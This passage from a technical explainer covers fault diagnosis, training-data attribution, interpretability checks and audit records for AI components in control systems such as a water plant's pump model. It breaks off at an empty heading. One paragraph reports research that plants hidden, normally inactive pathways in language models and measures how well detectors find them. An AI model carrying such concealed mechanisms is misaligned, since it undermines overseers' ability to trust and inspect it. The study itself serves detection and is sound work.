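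Recent extensions assume that only certain combinations of faults can occur, often so that the guarantee covers more faults. *The g-good-neighbor diagnosability of product networks under the PMC model* (2025) studies fault patterns that leave every healthy unit with at least *g* healthy neighbours. *The cyclic diagnosability of Cayley graphs generated by transposition triangle-free unicyclic graphs* (2026) considers patterns that split the network into pieces, at least two of which contain a loop. These assumptions suit large, regular networks of processors but have little bearing on a plant with three instruments, where faults spread through power cables and training records. Engineers can still apply the underlying test there by listing the combinations of faults they consider plausible and checking whether any two could produce the same syndrome.

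### Diagnostic graphs for self-driving cars

Real tests are also less reliable than the 1960s model assumes. *A Distributed System-level Diagnosis Model for the Implementation of Unreliable Failure Detectors* (2022) describes later work in which even healthy units can make mistakes when testing. Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022) allow for such mistakes in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, which covers the software a self-driving car uses to detect obstacles.

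They begin with a list of failure modes, such as "the camera's detector has missed an object". A diagnostic test passes or fails, and its scope is the set of failure modes that it checks. Comparing the camera's obstacles with those from LiDAR, a laser scanner, has failures of both detectors in its scope. Antonante and colleagues distinguish three grades of test:

- An OR test fails exactly when something in its scope is wrong.
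- A Weak-OR test is equally reliable unless everything in its scope is wrong, in which case it may pass or fail. Two classifiers trained on similar data may give the same wrong label, for example.
- A Weaker-OR test passes when everything is healthy and may give either result otherwise.

A diagnostic graph connects each failure mode to the tests that check it. It can also contain known relations between failure modes, such as that a module has failed if its output is wrong. At the water plant, engineers could add the relation "if the power supply fails, the sensor and the flow balance are both wrong" and a voltmeter to test the supply. A low voltage reading would then separate the two identical rows in the table.

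The team tried three ways of working back from test results to faults. The deterministic method looks for the smallest set of faults that explains every failed test. With *x*ᵢ = 1 if failure mode *i* is present and 0 if it is absent, it solves

minimise Σ *x*ᵢ, subject to Σ *x*ᵢ ≥ 1 over the scope of every failed test,

together with the known relations. The probabilistic method gives each test a probability *d*ᵢ of detecting failure mode *i* and a probability *a*ᵢ of a false alarm about it, so that

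P(test passes) = Π (1 − *d*ᵢ)^*x*ᵢ (1 − *a*ᵢ)^(1 − *x*ᵢ), multiplied over the test's scope.

If *d* is 0.9 and *a* is 0.02 for both camera and LiDAR, and only the camera has failed, the comparison passes with probability 0.1 × 0.98, or about 10%. A factor graph, which represents a joint probability as a product of such terms, gives the most likely combination of faults. The third method trains a graph neural network on labelled examples to predict the faults directly.

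Antonante and colleagues tested these methods in a simulator on Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. The system had detectors for camera, LiDAR and radar, plus a module that fused their results. Eighteen tests compared the outputs in pairs every 0.3 seconds, in ten difficult scenarios that included an overturned truck and two turkeys in the road. The simulator supplied the true answers. The team kept 165 of the 1,650 snapshots for the final test. The baselines were two simple rules. One marked everything in the scope of a failed test as faulty, and the other marked whichever component ranked lower on a fixed reliability list.

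| Method | Identification accuracy, all | Outputs only | Modules only | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor graph | 93.3% | 96.7% | 83.0% | 76.7% |
| Best graph neural network | 92.8% | 96.5% | 82.0% | 76.7% |
| Reliability ranking | 92.4% | 94.7% | 85.6% | 89.1% |
| Smallest set of faults | 91.1% | 93.7% | 83.2% | 89.1% |
| Blame everything | 84.9% | 89.1% | 72.1% | 89.1% |

The factor graph is best overall at identifying faults, but its lead over a fixed ranking is under one percentage point, and the ranking is better at identifying faulty modules. The simple rules are best at detecting whether anything is wrong, because they raise an alarm whenever any test fails, whereas the factor graph sometimes treats a failed test as a false alarm.

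The accuracy figures also make every method look better than it is, because most outputs were healthy. Of the output faults that the factor graph reported, 85% were real, and it found 67% of those present. These rates imply that about 146 of the 1,980 output labels in the test were real faults, of which it found 98. A method that called every output healthy would therefore have scored 92.6%, more than the rule that blames everything.

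The number of simultaneous faults that a diagnostic graph is guaranteed to identify depends heavily on the grade of test. Antonante and colleagues calculated that their graph could identify up to five with OR tests and up to three with Weak-OR tests. With Weaker-OR tests the number is zero, because even a single fault might pass every test. Their deterministic experiments assumed Weaker-OR tests, which was probably realistic. The test for missed objects compares only the number of obstacles, so a detector that misses a cyclist and falsely detects a post would pass.

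They also guarantee, with confidence 1 − δ, that the expected number of wrong labels per snapshot is at most the measured average plus *N*√(ln(2/δ)/(2*m*)), for *N* failure modes and *m* independent snapshots. The factor graph averaged about 1.1 wrong labels among 16 failure modes. For 165 snapshots and 95% confidence, the added margin is 1.7, more than the average itself. The snapshots were taken 0.3 seconds apart and are far from independent, so the true margin should be wider.

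In another scenario, a deer crossed the road. The radar detected it and the camera did not, so the comparison between them failed and the monitor raised an alarm 7.19 seconds before the collision. The car needed only 1.4 seconds to stop. The deer then moved out of the radar's field of view and into the LiDAR's, but the LiDAR also missed it. For a few metres none of the detectors reported the deer, so their outputs matched and every test passed. The alarm went off again only when the radar picked up the deer again. Over ten runs in different light and weather, the first alarm came an average of 7.54 seconds before the collision, with no false alarms. A controller that braked at the first alarm would have stopped the car in time, but one that waited for the alarm to persist might not have.

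### Faults that reveal themselves over time

Comparing instruments works when several measure the same thing at once, but other faults show up only in a sequence of events. In 1995 Sampath and colleagues defined diagnosability for systems that move through discrete states and whose logs record some events but not faults. Such a system is diagnosable if there is a fixed number *D* such that, at most *D* events after any fault, the log is consistent only with histories that contain the fault.

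Suppose a valve at the plant sticks shut. The log records the commands "open valve" and "start pump", and a flow sensor adds "flow" or "no flow". If nothing else can stop the water, "no flow" after both commands reveals the fault within one pumping cycle. Without the flow sensor, the log would be the same whether the valve worked or not, so it would never reveal the fault, however long the plant ran.

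Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, gives an equivalent test. A system fails the definition for a given *D* if two possible histories produce identical logs, one with a fault at least *D* steps in the past and the other with no fault. A program can search for such a pair by running two copies of the system's model side by side, in time polynomial in the size of the model and *D*. According to *Active prognosis and diagnosis of modular discrete-event systems* (2025), the wait for a diagnosis in a diagnosable system, counted in observations, never exceeds the number of states of the observer, a machine that tracks every state the system could be in given the log. This limit can be very large, because an observer may have exponentially more states than the system.

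These checks can go wrong when a fault stops the system. *A remark on diagnosability verification* (2026) found that a published method still assumed that the system never halts and never runs forever without producing a log entry, although its description claimed to remove both assumptions. The suggested repair was to let a halted system repeat an invisible event, but in the paper's counterexample this makes a diagnosable system undiagnosable. Operators of a plant whose controller may freeze after a fault should therefore check which definition their verification tool uses.

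The pump model's hidden fault is a hard case for this approach because, all winter, a model with the false hot-evening pattern can produce the same log as one without it. Bollig gives an abstract example with the same structure, in which a fault always becomes known eventually, but ordinary events may continue for any length of time before that, so no fixed *D* exists. The plant could create a bound by running simulated hot evenings through the model every month.

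Splitting the logs between organisations can also make it harder to rule out a fault. Suppose every fault leaves a mark in either the plant's log or the model supplier's log, but never in both. One of the two organisations will find out about any fault that occurs, but Bollig shows that neither may ever be able to confirm alone that no fault has occurred, since its own log would also be clean if the mark were in the other's.

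The larger obstacle for learned components is writing the model of events. Sampath and colleagues (1998), in *Active Diagnosis of Discrete-Event Systems*, say the approach suits failures that cause "a distinct change in the system status" without necessarily halting the system. A stuck valve causes such a change, but a slightly wrong estimate of the tank level may not. Daigle, Koutsoukos and Biswas (2007) note that such methods are hard to apply to complex continuous behaviour, and they first convert measurements into qualitative deviations from normal. The modeller also has to know that a fault is possible before adding it to the model. Antonante's team suggests including an "unknown failure mode", which allows for unanticipated faults but doesn't identify what to repair.

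### Diagnostic coverage

Functional safety, the engineering discipline concerned with dangerous malfunctions in control equipment, has a simpler measure. Schneider Electric's *diagnostic coverage* quotes the definition from IEC 61508, the general standard in this field, which refers specifically to dangerous hardware failures. If λ_DD is the rate of dangerous failures that automatic tests detect and λ_DU is the rate of those they miss, then

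diagnostic coverage = λ_DD / (λ_DD + λ_DU).

A sensor with two dangerous failures per million hours and 90% coverage has 0.2 undetected dangerous failures per million hours, or about one in 570 years. Because coverage is relative, it should be reported with the failure rate. A part with 100 dangerous failures per million hours and 99% coverage leaves one undetected in that time, while a part with two failures and 60% coverage leaves only 0.8. *In Compliance*, a trade magazine for engineers, makes the same distinction between the relative coverage metrics in ISO 26262, the car industry's standard, and the standard's absolute rate for random hardware failures.

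The ratio makes sense for hardware because parts wear out at rates that engineers can measure. *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) separates these random faults, which arise during a part's life, from systematic faults, which arise in design and manufacture. A false pattern learned from bad data is a systematic fault, so every copy of the model has it from the first day, whereas three pressure sensors of the same type will usually wear out at different times.

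A model's test error is the share of cases it gets wrong in a particular data set, and it changes when the cases do, so it is not a fixed failure rate. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) points out that assessors accept a very low error rate in hardware because nobody can eliminate random failures, and that trained models typically have some test error too. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, argue that faults in a training set or learning algorithm are specific to machine learning, but that the resulting failure, a wrong output for some input, is the same as in most software. They conclude that existing methods of failure analysis still apply. That is a good reason to trace what a wrong pump recommendation would do to the hospital, but it does not provide a stable failure rate for the formula.

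Suppose the pump model makes 20 harmful recommendations in winter, all caused by gaps in the sensor data, and a monitor catches 19 of them. The monitor's coverage is 95%. In summer the same gaps cause another 20, and the monitor again catches 19, but hot evenings cause 60 more and it catches none of those. Coverage falls to 24%, although neither the model nor the monitor has changed. Diagnostic coverage is still the right measure for the computer that runs the model. Engineers can randomly alter the model's stored weights, as the 2018 paper suggests, and count how many alterations the safety checks detect. This test measures protection against corrupted memory, so a model that had learned the wrong pattern would still pass.

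## Tracing a wrong output to training data or model internals

Suppose the plant's engineers have found that the bad advice on the hot evening came from the pump model and not from a sensor or the network. The right repair depends on why the model was wrong. If the training records were corrupt, the engineers need to clean them and retrain. If the training code contained a mistake, retraining on clean records would reproduce the fault. If the records contained no similar evenings, the plant needs new data or a rule that hands such cases to an operator.

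### Retraining without the suspect records

Training-data attribution traces an output to the training examples behind it. The ideal test is to retrain the model without the suspect examples and run the same case again. If the plant leaves out the summer's records and the advice for the hot evening changes from "lower" to "raise", those records were a cause. Training usually involves randomness, such as the order of the examples, so engineers should train the model several times with and without the suspect examples to check that the change isn't due to chance.

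This test works well only if somebody already suspects the summer's records. An engineer with no suspicion could leave out each of the year's 105,120 records in turn, but that would take one training run per record. The engineer would probably find nothing, because the model would still learn the false pattern from thousands of other records from the same summer.

### Influence functions

Influence functions estimate the effect of leaving out an example without retraining. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, took the technique from robust statistics and used it to debug models and find errors in data sets. For *n* training examples, the predicted change in an output *f* when engineers remove example *i* is

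(1/*n*) × ∇*f*ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*ᵢ.

The gradient ∇*L*ᵢ describes how the model's error on example *i* changes as each parameter changes, and ∇*f* does the same for the output being investigated. The Hessian, *H*, measures the curvature of the average training error. Its inverse converts ∇*L*ᵢ into how far the example would move the parameters. An example therefore has a large influence if it moved the parameters in a direction that strongly affects this output.

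For example, suppose a model predicts the tank level at eight o'clock on hot evenings by averaging 20 past readings. Ten are correct at 2.4 metres and ten come from the bad summer at 2.6 metres, so the prediction is 2.5 metres. With half the squared error as the loss, ∇*f* and *H* are both 1, and ∇*L*ᵢ is the prediction minus the reading. For the removal of one bad reading, the formula gives (2.5 − 2.6)/20, a fall of 5 millimetres. The true fall, from averaging the other 19, is 5.3 millimetres. Removing all ten bad readings lowers the prediction by 10 centimetres, but the formula gives a fall of only 5 centimetres.

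The estimate is poor for large groups because the formula is a straight-line approximation. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) added a second-order term, which brought group estimates closer to the true effects in linear models.

The formula is harder to apply to deep networks. A model with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries, and the formula assumes that training has found a single best fit, which is rarely true of a deep network. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) treats the trained network as a logistic regression whose inputs are the network's gradients. It compresses those gradients by random projection, applies a known leave-one-out formula for logistic regression, and combines the results from a handful of trained models. On two standard tasks, it matched a method that trains thousands of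 models, in a hundredth to a thousandth of the computing time.

### Checking the estimates against actual retraining

Park and colleagues also defined the usual measure of accuracy, the linear datamodeling score (LDS). Each training example has a score τᵢ, its estimated contribution to the output. The tester draws *m* random subsets of the training data, *S*₁ to *S*ₘ, retrains the model on each and records the actual output *f*(*S*ⱼ). The predicted output is the sum of the scores of the examples in the subset. The LDS is the rank correlation ρ between the two lists:

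LDS = ρ( *f*(*S*ⱼ), Σ τᵢ over the examples in *S*ⱼ ), for *j* = 1 to *m*.

A score of 1 means the method puts the retrained models in exactly the right order, and 0 means it does no better than chance. The test requires about 100 to 500 retrained models. Because it compares only ranks, a method can score well while getting the size of every effect wrong. Testing on random subsets also gives little evidence about the effect of removing a concentrated block of records. If a tester drops a random 1% of the plant's records, about 99% of the records from the bad summer remain.

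*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) calculates influence exactly by differentiating through every step of the training run. It also fixes all the random choices, so it predicts how one particular model would have turned out. When Ilyas and Engstrom removed random 1% subsets of the training data, the LDS was 0.96 for a small image classifier, compared with 0.25 for the best older method. It was 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a language model with two billion parameters, on which the older methods did no better than guessing. The predictions became less accurate as more data was removed, up to the 20% maximum tested. A bad summer is about a quarter of a year's records, which is more than that maximum.

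Tracing each output takes three to five times as much computing as training the model once. That is reasonable for investigating one serious incident, but not for checking thousands of outputs. The method also requires a training process in which small changes to the data have smooth effects, so engineers may have to alter theirs.

Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, addressed the opposite case, in which engineers want to run many queries on one large model. Their method stores a compressed gradient for every training example and reuses it for each query. On GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters, they compared it with methods including LoGRA, which stores larger gradients; EK-FAC, which recomputes the gradients for each batch of queries; and RepSim, which looks for examples that the model represents similarly to the query.

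| Method | LDS | Storage | Time for 487 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.394 | 2.1 GiB | 20 hours |
| LoRIF, largest version | 0.343 | 511 GiB | 287 seconds |
| LoGRA, largest version | 0.312 | 575 GiB | 211 seconds |
| LoRIF, medium version | 0.207 | 16.6 GiB | 25.5 seconds |
| LoRIF, small version | 0.139 | 4.1 GiB | 2.9 seconds |
| RepSim | 0.010 | 0.3 GiB | 0.15 seconds |

Even the best of these correlations is modest. The team also ran LoRIF on a model with 70 billion parameters and 3.8 million fine-tuning examples, where it answered 1,000 queries in 14 minutes. Retraining a model of that size hundreds of times is infeasible, so they used a substitute test. They trained the model for one more step on the examples each method ranked highest, and checked whether the model's answer became more probable. LoRIF scored 0.391% on this test and LoGRA 0.177%. But the test measures how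 the examples affect the finished model, and their effect during the original training may have been different.

Checking an attribution can take far more compute than producing it. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models learn grammar, used 190 GPU-hours to compute influence scores and about 5,700 hours on faster GPUs to train 275 models, 270 of them for validation. For a single incident, it takes less compute to use the scores to select a group of suspect records, then retrain a few times without that group.

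### Planted facts with a known source

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, tested attribution methods without retraining. They fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter language model on invented facts, such as a made-up function that always returns the same value. The model could have learned each fact only from the documents that stated it, so those are the documents a method should find. If *N* documents state a fact, a method's recall is the share of them that it ranks in its top *N*.

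When the number of documents per fact rose from one to 50, TRAK's recall fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1, and EK-FAC's fell from 0.70 to 0.45. When the team added irrelevant documents worded like the test question, TRAK's recall dropped to almost zero. BM25, a keyword search that doesn't examine the model, did well throughout, although the invented names made keyword matching easy. The comparison took about 2,400 GPU-hours.

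Yu and colleagues traced the failures to two causes. The methods average over every word of a document, although only a few words state the fact. They also use the gradient of the ordinary training loss, which contains the factor 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the correct word. When *p* is 0.99, this factor shrinks the word's gradient to a hundredth, so the facts the model has learned best barely affect the scores. Removing the factor and counting only the ten highest-scoring words raised average recall by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method.

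The first correction also helped on real facts. When the team removed TRAK's top-ranked documents and retrained the model, its accuracy on those facts fell by 8% with the original scores and 40% with the corrected ones. The pump model's summer resembles the hard case because thousands of similar records support one false pattern. A plain search for past evenings like the one that went wrong is therefore a sensible baseline for any attribution tool.

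### Which inputs influenced the output

Feature attribution scores each part of a single input by how much it contributed to the output. For a picture, the scores form a saliency map that highlights the important areas. To check the scores, a tester can run a deletion test, removing the highest-scoring parts first and comparing the change in output with the change from removing parts at random. The test's weakness is that deletion creates strange inputs. For example, if the tester deletes a pump model's tank-level reading by setting it to zero, the output may change because zero means an empty tank, rather than because the reading is missing.

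*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) proposed two randomisation tests. The first compares a trained model's saliency map with one from an untrained model with random parameters. The second compares the trained model's map with one from a model trained on shuffled labels. If the map hardly changes, it can't be explaining what the model learned. The paper also showed that an edge detector, which uses no model, produces images much like some saliency maps. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), only two of the methods tested fully passed both tests.

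*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objects that the test results depend on the images used. Guided backpropagation, one of the methods the original tests had faulted, passed on images that contained several objects, only one of which determined the label. Failure on one set of images therefore does not rule a method out for all images, but any method still needs testing on the plant's own data, even if it has passed elsewhere.

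Planted faults give a more direct test. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), researchers trained a classifier on pictures of dogs and birds whose backgrounds predicted the label. The saliency maps correctly highlighted the background. But when they mislabelled training examples, the maps looked much the same as with correct labels. The pump model's fault also comes from mislabelled training examples. Feature attribution would show that the tank level and the weather forecast mattered on the hot evening, but it would show the same for a sound model.

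The background test was also easier than a real investigation, because the researchers knew what to look for. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) reports that a false signal is much harder to recognise when nobody has identified it in advance.

### Locating the cause inside the model

Other methods change the model's internal values and observe the effect. In causal tracing, which the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) describes, engineers run the model on a normal input and on a corrupted one. They then repeat the corrupted run with one internal value copied from the normal run. The indirect effect of that value is

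P(original answer, value restored) − P(original answer, corrupted run).

A large effect suggests that this part of the model carries information the answer needs. Testing every part requires a great many runs.

Researchers often look for a circuit, a small set of connected parts that accounts for the model's behaviour on a task. They usually test it by replacing the signals from the rest of the model, for instance with averages, and comparing the output with the full model's. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) found that this comparison hides how poorly circuits can reproduce the model's mistakes. They examined four circuits on a task in which GPT-2 small has to finish a sentence with the right name. The circuits gave the same answer as the model in 97.3% to 99.5% of the cases the model got right, but reproduced only 11.4% to 41.7% of its mistakes.

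A diagnosis has to explain a model's mistakes, but these can be too rare to have much effect on an overall score. In one study, the model made 225 mistakes in 26,000 test cases. Adding some omitted parts of the model to one circuit raised the share of mistakes it reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1%, with almost no loss on correct answers, so the original circuit had left out information that the model contained.

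The scores that researchers use to choose between circuits are also unreliable. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of equally large circuits from four discovery methods. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, the circuit that ranked higher on the usual score agreed less often with the model on new cases. Some of these reversals may be noise, since each ranking used only 100 prompts, but hundreds of reversals in an earlier experiment involved a gap of at least five percentage points.

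An intervention can produce the expected answer through a route that the model never normally uses. To test for this, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways, inactive on every ordinary test prompt, in four language models with up to seven billion parameters. On one task, common measures of how unnatural an intervention is were worse than chance at identifying the successes that depended on a planted pathway, with AUROCs of 0.21 to 0.46. Liu and Chen's own detector scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the pathway pushed individual units outside their normal range. When every unit stayed within its range, the basic version scored only 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions showed detectable signs of the problem, so it may be uncommon in practice.

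*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that there is no established way to obtain a provably correct circuit for a real language model, so these experiments need test models with a known answer built in. In the InterpBench benchmark, for example, a small model is trained to carry out the same steps as a short program.

Engineers can also plant mistakes in the training code. In *Hierarchical Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Transformer Architectures*, Jahan, Rajput and colleagues (2026) built 5,556 labelled training runs this way, using transformers, the design behind most language models. Their tool, DEFault++, measures each component during training, then reports whether there is a fault, which component it affects and the likely cause. Its F1 score for detection, which balances missed faults against false alarms, was 0.83 to 0.91. The tool targets faults like one found in a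 real software library, where fine-tuning updated parameters that the model no longer used. Training appeared normal, but the model's behaviour never changed. Corrupt sensor records are a different problem, since the code can be working correctly.

### Do explanations shorten repairs?

Repair time runs from the alarm until the system is back in service and engineers have checked the fix. It affects how much of the time the system is available:

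availability = time between failures / (time between failures + repair time).

If the pump model fails after every 90 days of service and takes ten days to repair, it is available 90% of the time. Cutting the repair to two days raises that to 98%. A fair trial of an explanation tool would give engineers the same planted faults with and without the tool and measure how long they take to reach the correct diagnosis, since a quick wrong answer only delays the repair.

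The study by Jahan and colleagues comes closest. With their tool's help, 21 developers chose the right repair 83.3% of the time, up from 57.1%. This is a large gain in accuracy, but the figures don't measure how long the repairs took. General-purpose tools have done worse. In a study reported in *Explainability for Embedding AI* (2025), participants had trouble finding deliberately added faults even in fairly simple examples, although their tools were not designed for debugging.

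Studies that did measure time had mixed results. In *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025), non-experts judged a model's predictions in 12.9 seconds each with one kind of explanation and 15.7 with another, but the paper doesn't compare either time with having no explanation. They also rated explanations as less helpful when the model was wrong, which is when an engineer needs them. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), eight people scored sleep recordings with an AI's help. A transparent version made them more accurate but roughly doubled the time they took.

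Satisfaction surveys are a poor substitute for measuring whether explanations speed up repairs. In *Explainability and Transparency of Classifiers for Air-Handling Unit Faults*, building engineers became more confident in a diagnosis when it came with a tailored explanation, but a convincing wrong explanation could have the same effect. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026) assumes that convincing wrong explanations mislead operators, but acknowledges that nobody has tested this in its setting and suggests that even ten participants would be enough for a first answer. It is plausible that explanations speed up repairs in a control room, but there is little direct evidence that they do.

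### Using a readable model from the start

In a 2019 article, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models, such as short lists of rules, instead of black boxes with explanations added afterwards. She argued that a separate explanation must be wrong in some cases, because an explanation that always matched the model would be equivalent to it. She also argued that interpretable models often lose little or no accuracy when the inputs are structured and meaningful.

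The first argument is weakened by the fact that an incomplete explanation can still identify the right fault. Experiments with planted faults can measure how often this happens. Zhang and colleagues' results still support Rudin's worry, because the circuits they tested were least faithful on the model's mistakes.

The usual reply to the second is that many tasks have no short list of meaningful inputs. A system that locates a runway in a camera image starts from pixels, and no simple rule about individual pixels would work. People can also miss mistakes in a readable rule. One that overestimates the water in the tank by 20 centimetres may look reasonable to an engineer with no other measurement to check it against. And the sleep study suggests that reading a transparent system's reasoning takes time, which matters if an operator has to do it every five minutes.

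Rudin's case is strong for the pump model, though, because the model has four familiar inputs and engineers could plot how its advice changes with the temperature. The supplier of a more complex model should have to show that it prevents harmful recommendations that the simple one would make. If the simple model retrains in seconds, the plant can also run the ideal attribution test, retraining without each month of records in turn to see which omission changes the advice for the hot evening.

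## Keeping records from which a decision can be reconstructed

Engineers can retrain the pump model without a suspect month's data only if the plant has kept the training data, the training code and a record of which version was running on the hot evening. An outside investigator needs the same material and some assurance that nobody has altered it.

Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, distinguish an audit, which is a "systematic, independent, and evidence-based evaluation" of a system against set standards, from auditability, which is a property of the system and the organisation that runs it. Auditability depends on their documents, logs and procedures. It also differs from explainability, because a plant could explain every recommendation to its operators without keeping a record of any of them.

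Even a simple system needs records. From 2012 to 2023, the Dutch student-finance agency used a rule with three factors, including how far students lived from their parents, to help check student grants. The rule indirectly discriminated against students with a non-European migration background. External auditors could show this because the agency gave them its data and documents. The government later announced €61 million in compensation.

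Verma and colleagues describe technical, organisational, methodological and regulatory obstacles to auditability. Many models are opaque, and their training sets are enormous. Developers often regard documentation as slow and optional. Auditors lack agreed metrics, and an interview study with 35 of them found that existing tools did not support accountability well enough. Regulations tend to state abstract principles and give auditors little protection from lawsuits. A small pump model avoids most of the technical obstacles, but one that learns continually has no fixed training set to examine and may change before the audit ends. The plant would have to save a numbered copy of the model after every update.

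### Deciding what the records must settle

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) recommends starting from a claim that someone will want to check. The claim must specify a policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records that would settle the claim and who writes them, and a rule for reaching a verdict. "Our operators supervise the pump model" specifies none of these. A checkable version might be "From June to August, a signed-in operator accepted or rejected every 'lower' recommendation within five minutes, according to the control-room log."

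The records can support the claim, contradict it or leave it undecidable. If the control-room log is complete, one unreviewed recommendation contradicts the claim. Support is harder to establish because it also requires evidence that no recommendation is missing. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that omitting a single required field can make a policy undecidable, however many events the log contains. For example, if the plant's log omits the operator's identity, it cannot show who reviewed a recommendation.

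### The record of one recommendation

| Item | What the plant should keep | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Input | All four inputs exactly as the model received them | Whether the model or its data were wrong |
| Model version | A hash of the model file | Which model to rerun |
| Settings | Thresholds and software versions | Whether a changed setting altered the advice |
| Output | The recommendation and its confidence | Whether a rerun gives the same result |
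| Monitor state | Each monitor's score, threshold and on/off status | Whether a monitor missed the fault or was off |
| Human action | Who accepted or overrode the advice | Whether the advice reached the pump |
| Time | The times of input, advice and action, from one clock | The order of events |

A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file, and practically any change to the file produces a different hash. The weather forecast is probably the easiest input to lose, because the weather service replaces it within hours and the temperature that actually occurred is no substitute. Limited storage is rarely a good reason for not keeping records, since at one kilobyte per recommendation, a year's records take up about 105 megabytes.

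The record of the human action should contain more than a tick. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) gives an example in which an assistant drafts doctors' notes and some patients' follow-up appointments are then late. Investigators would need to know which version of the assistant was active and how often doctors accepted its drafts with hardly any changes. At the plant, the time between advice and acceptance would give a similar clue about whether anyone was really checking the advice.

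### Rebuilding the model

A saved model file is enough to repeat a recommendation, but finding out why the model learned a false pattern may require training it again. Ojewale and colleagues would record the source of each data set, the cleaning steps, the exact version used, the training settings and the test results that justified release. They also treat approvals and waivers as separate records, with reasons attached. To rebuild the model exactly, the plant also needs the training code, the software library versions and the random seeds, the starting numbers that determine the random choices in training.

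An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a system's components. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group's *Linee guida G7 12 maggio 2026 trasparenza componenti sistemi di IA* (2026) sets out voluntary minimum contents for one, including the data's origin and hashes of the model and data sets. WaterISAC's *CISA and Partners Release Joint Guidance* adds that such a list can help utilities see which external services an AI tool relies on. But the G7 minimum contents do not include training code or random seeds, so a model may still be impossible to rebuild even if its bill of materials is complete.

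Most bills of materials are far from complete. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, generated them for 97,940 models on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. The average completeness score was 54 out of 100. Only 39% named a data set and 25% gave any hyperparameters, the settings that control training. Nearly all had something in the description field, but only 211 of the descriptions were meaningful. The software that compiles the bills may be part of the problem. *ES-Trace* (2026) cites a study that attributed 99.18% of missing fields to information that was absent from the model's documentation page or in a section the software did not use.

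### Four measures of a plant's records

| Measure | Calculation | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Replay rate | Sampled decisions whose rerun matches the recorded output / all sampled decisions | Replay is established in software debugging, but definitions for AI vary |
| Known-origin share | Training records with a documented source and processing history / all training records | No agreed definition |
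| Answer time | Time from an auditor's question to an answer with evidence | Only related measures proposed |
| Tamper detection | Altered logs flagged / altered logs tested, with the false-alarm rate | Established for later edits, experimental for omissions and false entries |

Decisions with missing records should count as failures when calculating the replay rate. If 300 randomly chosen recommendations all replay correctly, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that at most 1% of all recommendations would fail to do so.

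*Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (2026) separates two quantities that a replay test can confuse. Current reproducibility measures whether today's system keeps giving the same answer. For each of |*C*| cases, the tester runs the system *K* times and counts the most common action, *m*_c:

Current reproducibility = (1 / |*C*|) × Σ_c (*m*_c / *K*)

Historical reproducibility measures whether rerunning the stored input gives the recorded action. Suppose the plant has retrained its model since the hot evening and now runs the stored input ten times. If the new model recommends "raise" every time, current reproducibility is 100%, but historical reproducibility is zero because the original advice was "lower". The auditor needs the old model to reproduce that advice. Even a perfect replay rate wouldn't show that the advice was good, because the old model would repeat any mistake it made.

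The known-origin share has a similar limitation. The bad summer's readings had a well-documented origin, but they came from a faulty level sensor. Documenting origins helps later, when somebody discovers the fault and can find every record and model version it affected.

Nian and colleagues propose "audit detection latency", the time from a violation to its discovery, which also includes any period before somebody asks a question. They also suggest measuring the share of actions that appear in the log and the share of policies for which auditors can tell from the log whether they were followed, but they let each organisation set the pass marks. The plant could measure its answer time with a drill in which the hospital picks ten past moments at random and times how long the plant takes to produce the full record of each.

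### Why a rerun may give a different answer

Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of additions can change the total. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A language-model server often processes several users' requests together, and the size of the batch changes the order of its additions. If two possible words are almost tied, the rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the output may then differ.

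Engineers can keep the order of calculations fixed, but this slows the system. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, in which an eight-billion-parameter model gave identical outputs in 1,000 runs, but throughput fell by about 61.5%. *LLM-42* (2026) proposes generating text quickly, recalculating it in a fixed order and going back wherever the two versions differ. Operators can limit the recalculation to the requests that need it.

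The supplier of a hosted model may also install a new version under the old name, and controlling the arithmetic does not prevent this. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) therefore recommends recording each model output and reporting how often reruns match it. The same paper found that a model replayed exactly when it ran locally, one request at a time and with a fixed seed. The pump model could run this way. For other systems, *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) suggests the looser test of whether any difference affects the process. Two differently worded explanations for "raise" would pass.

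### Hash chains and signatures

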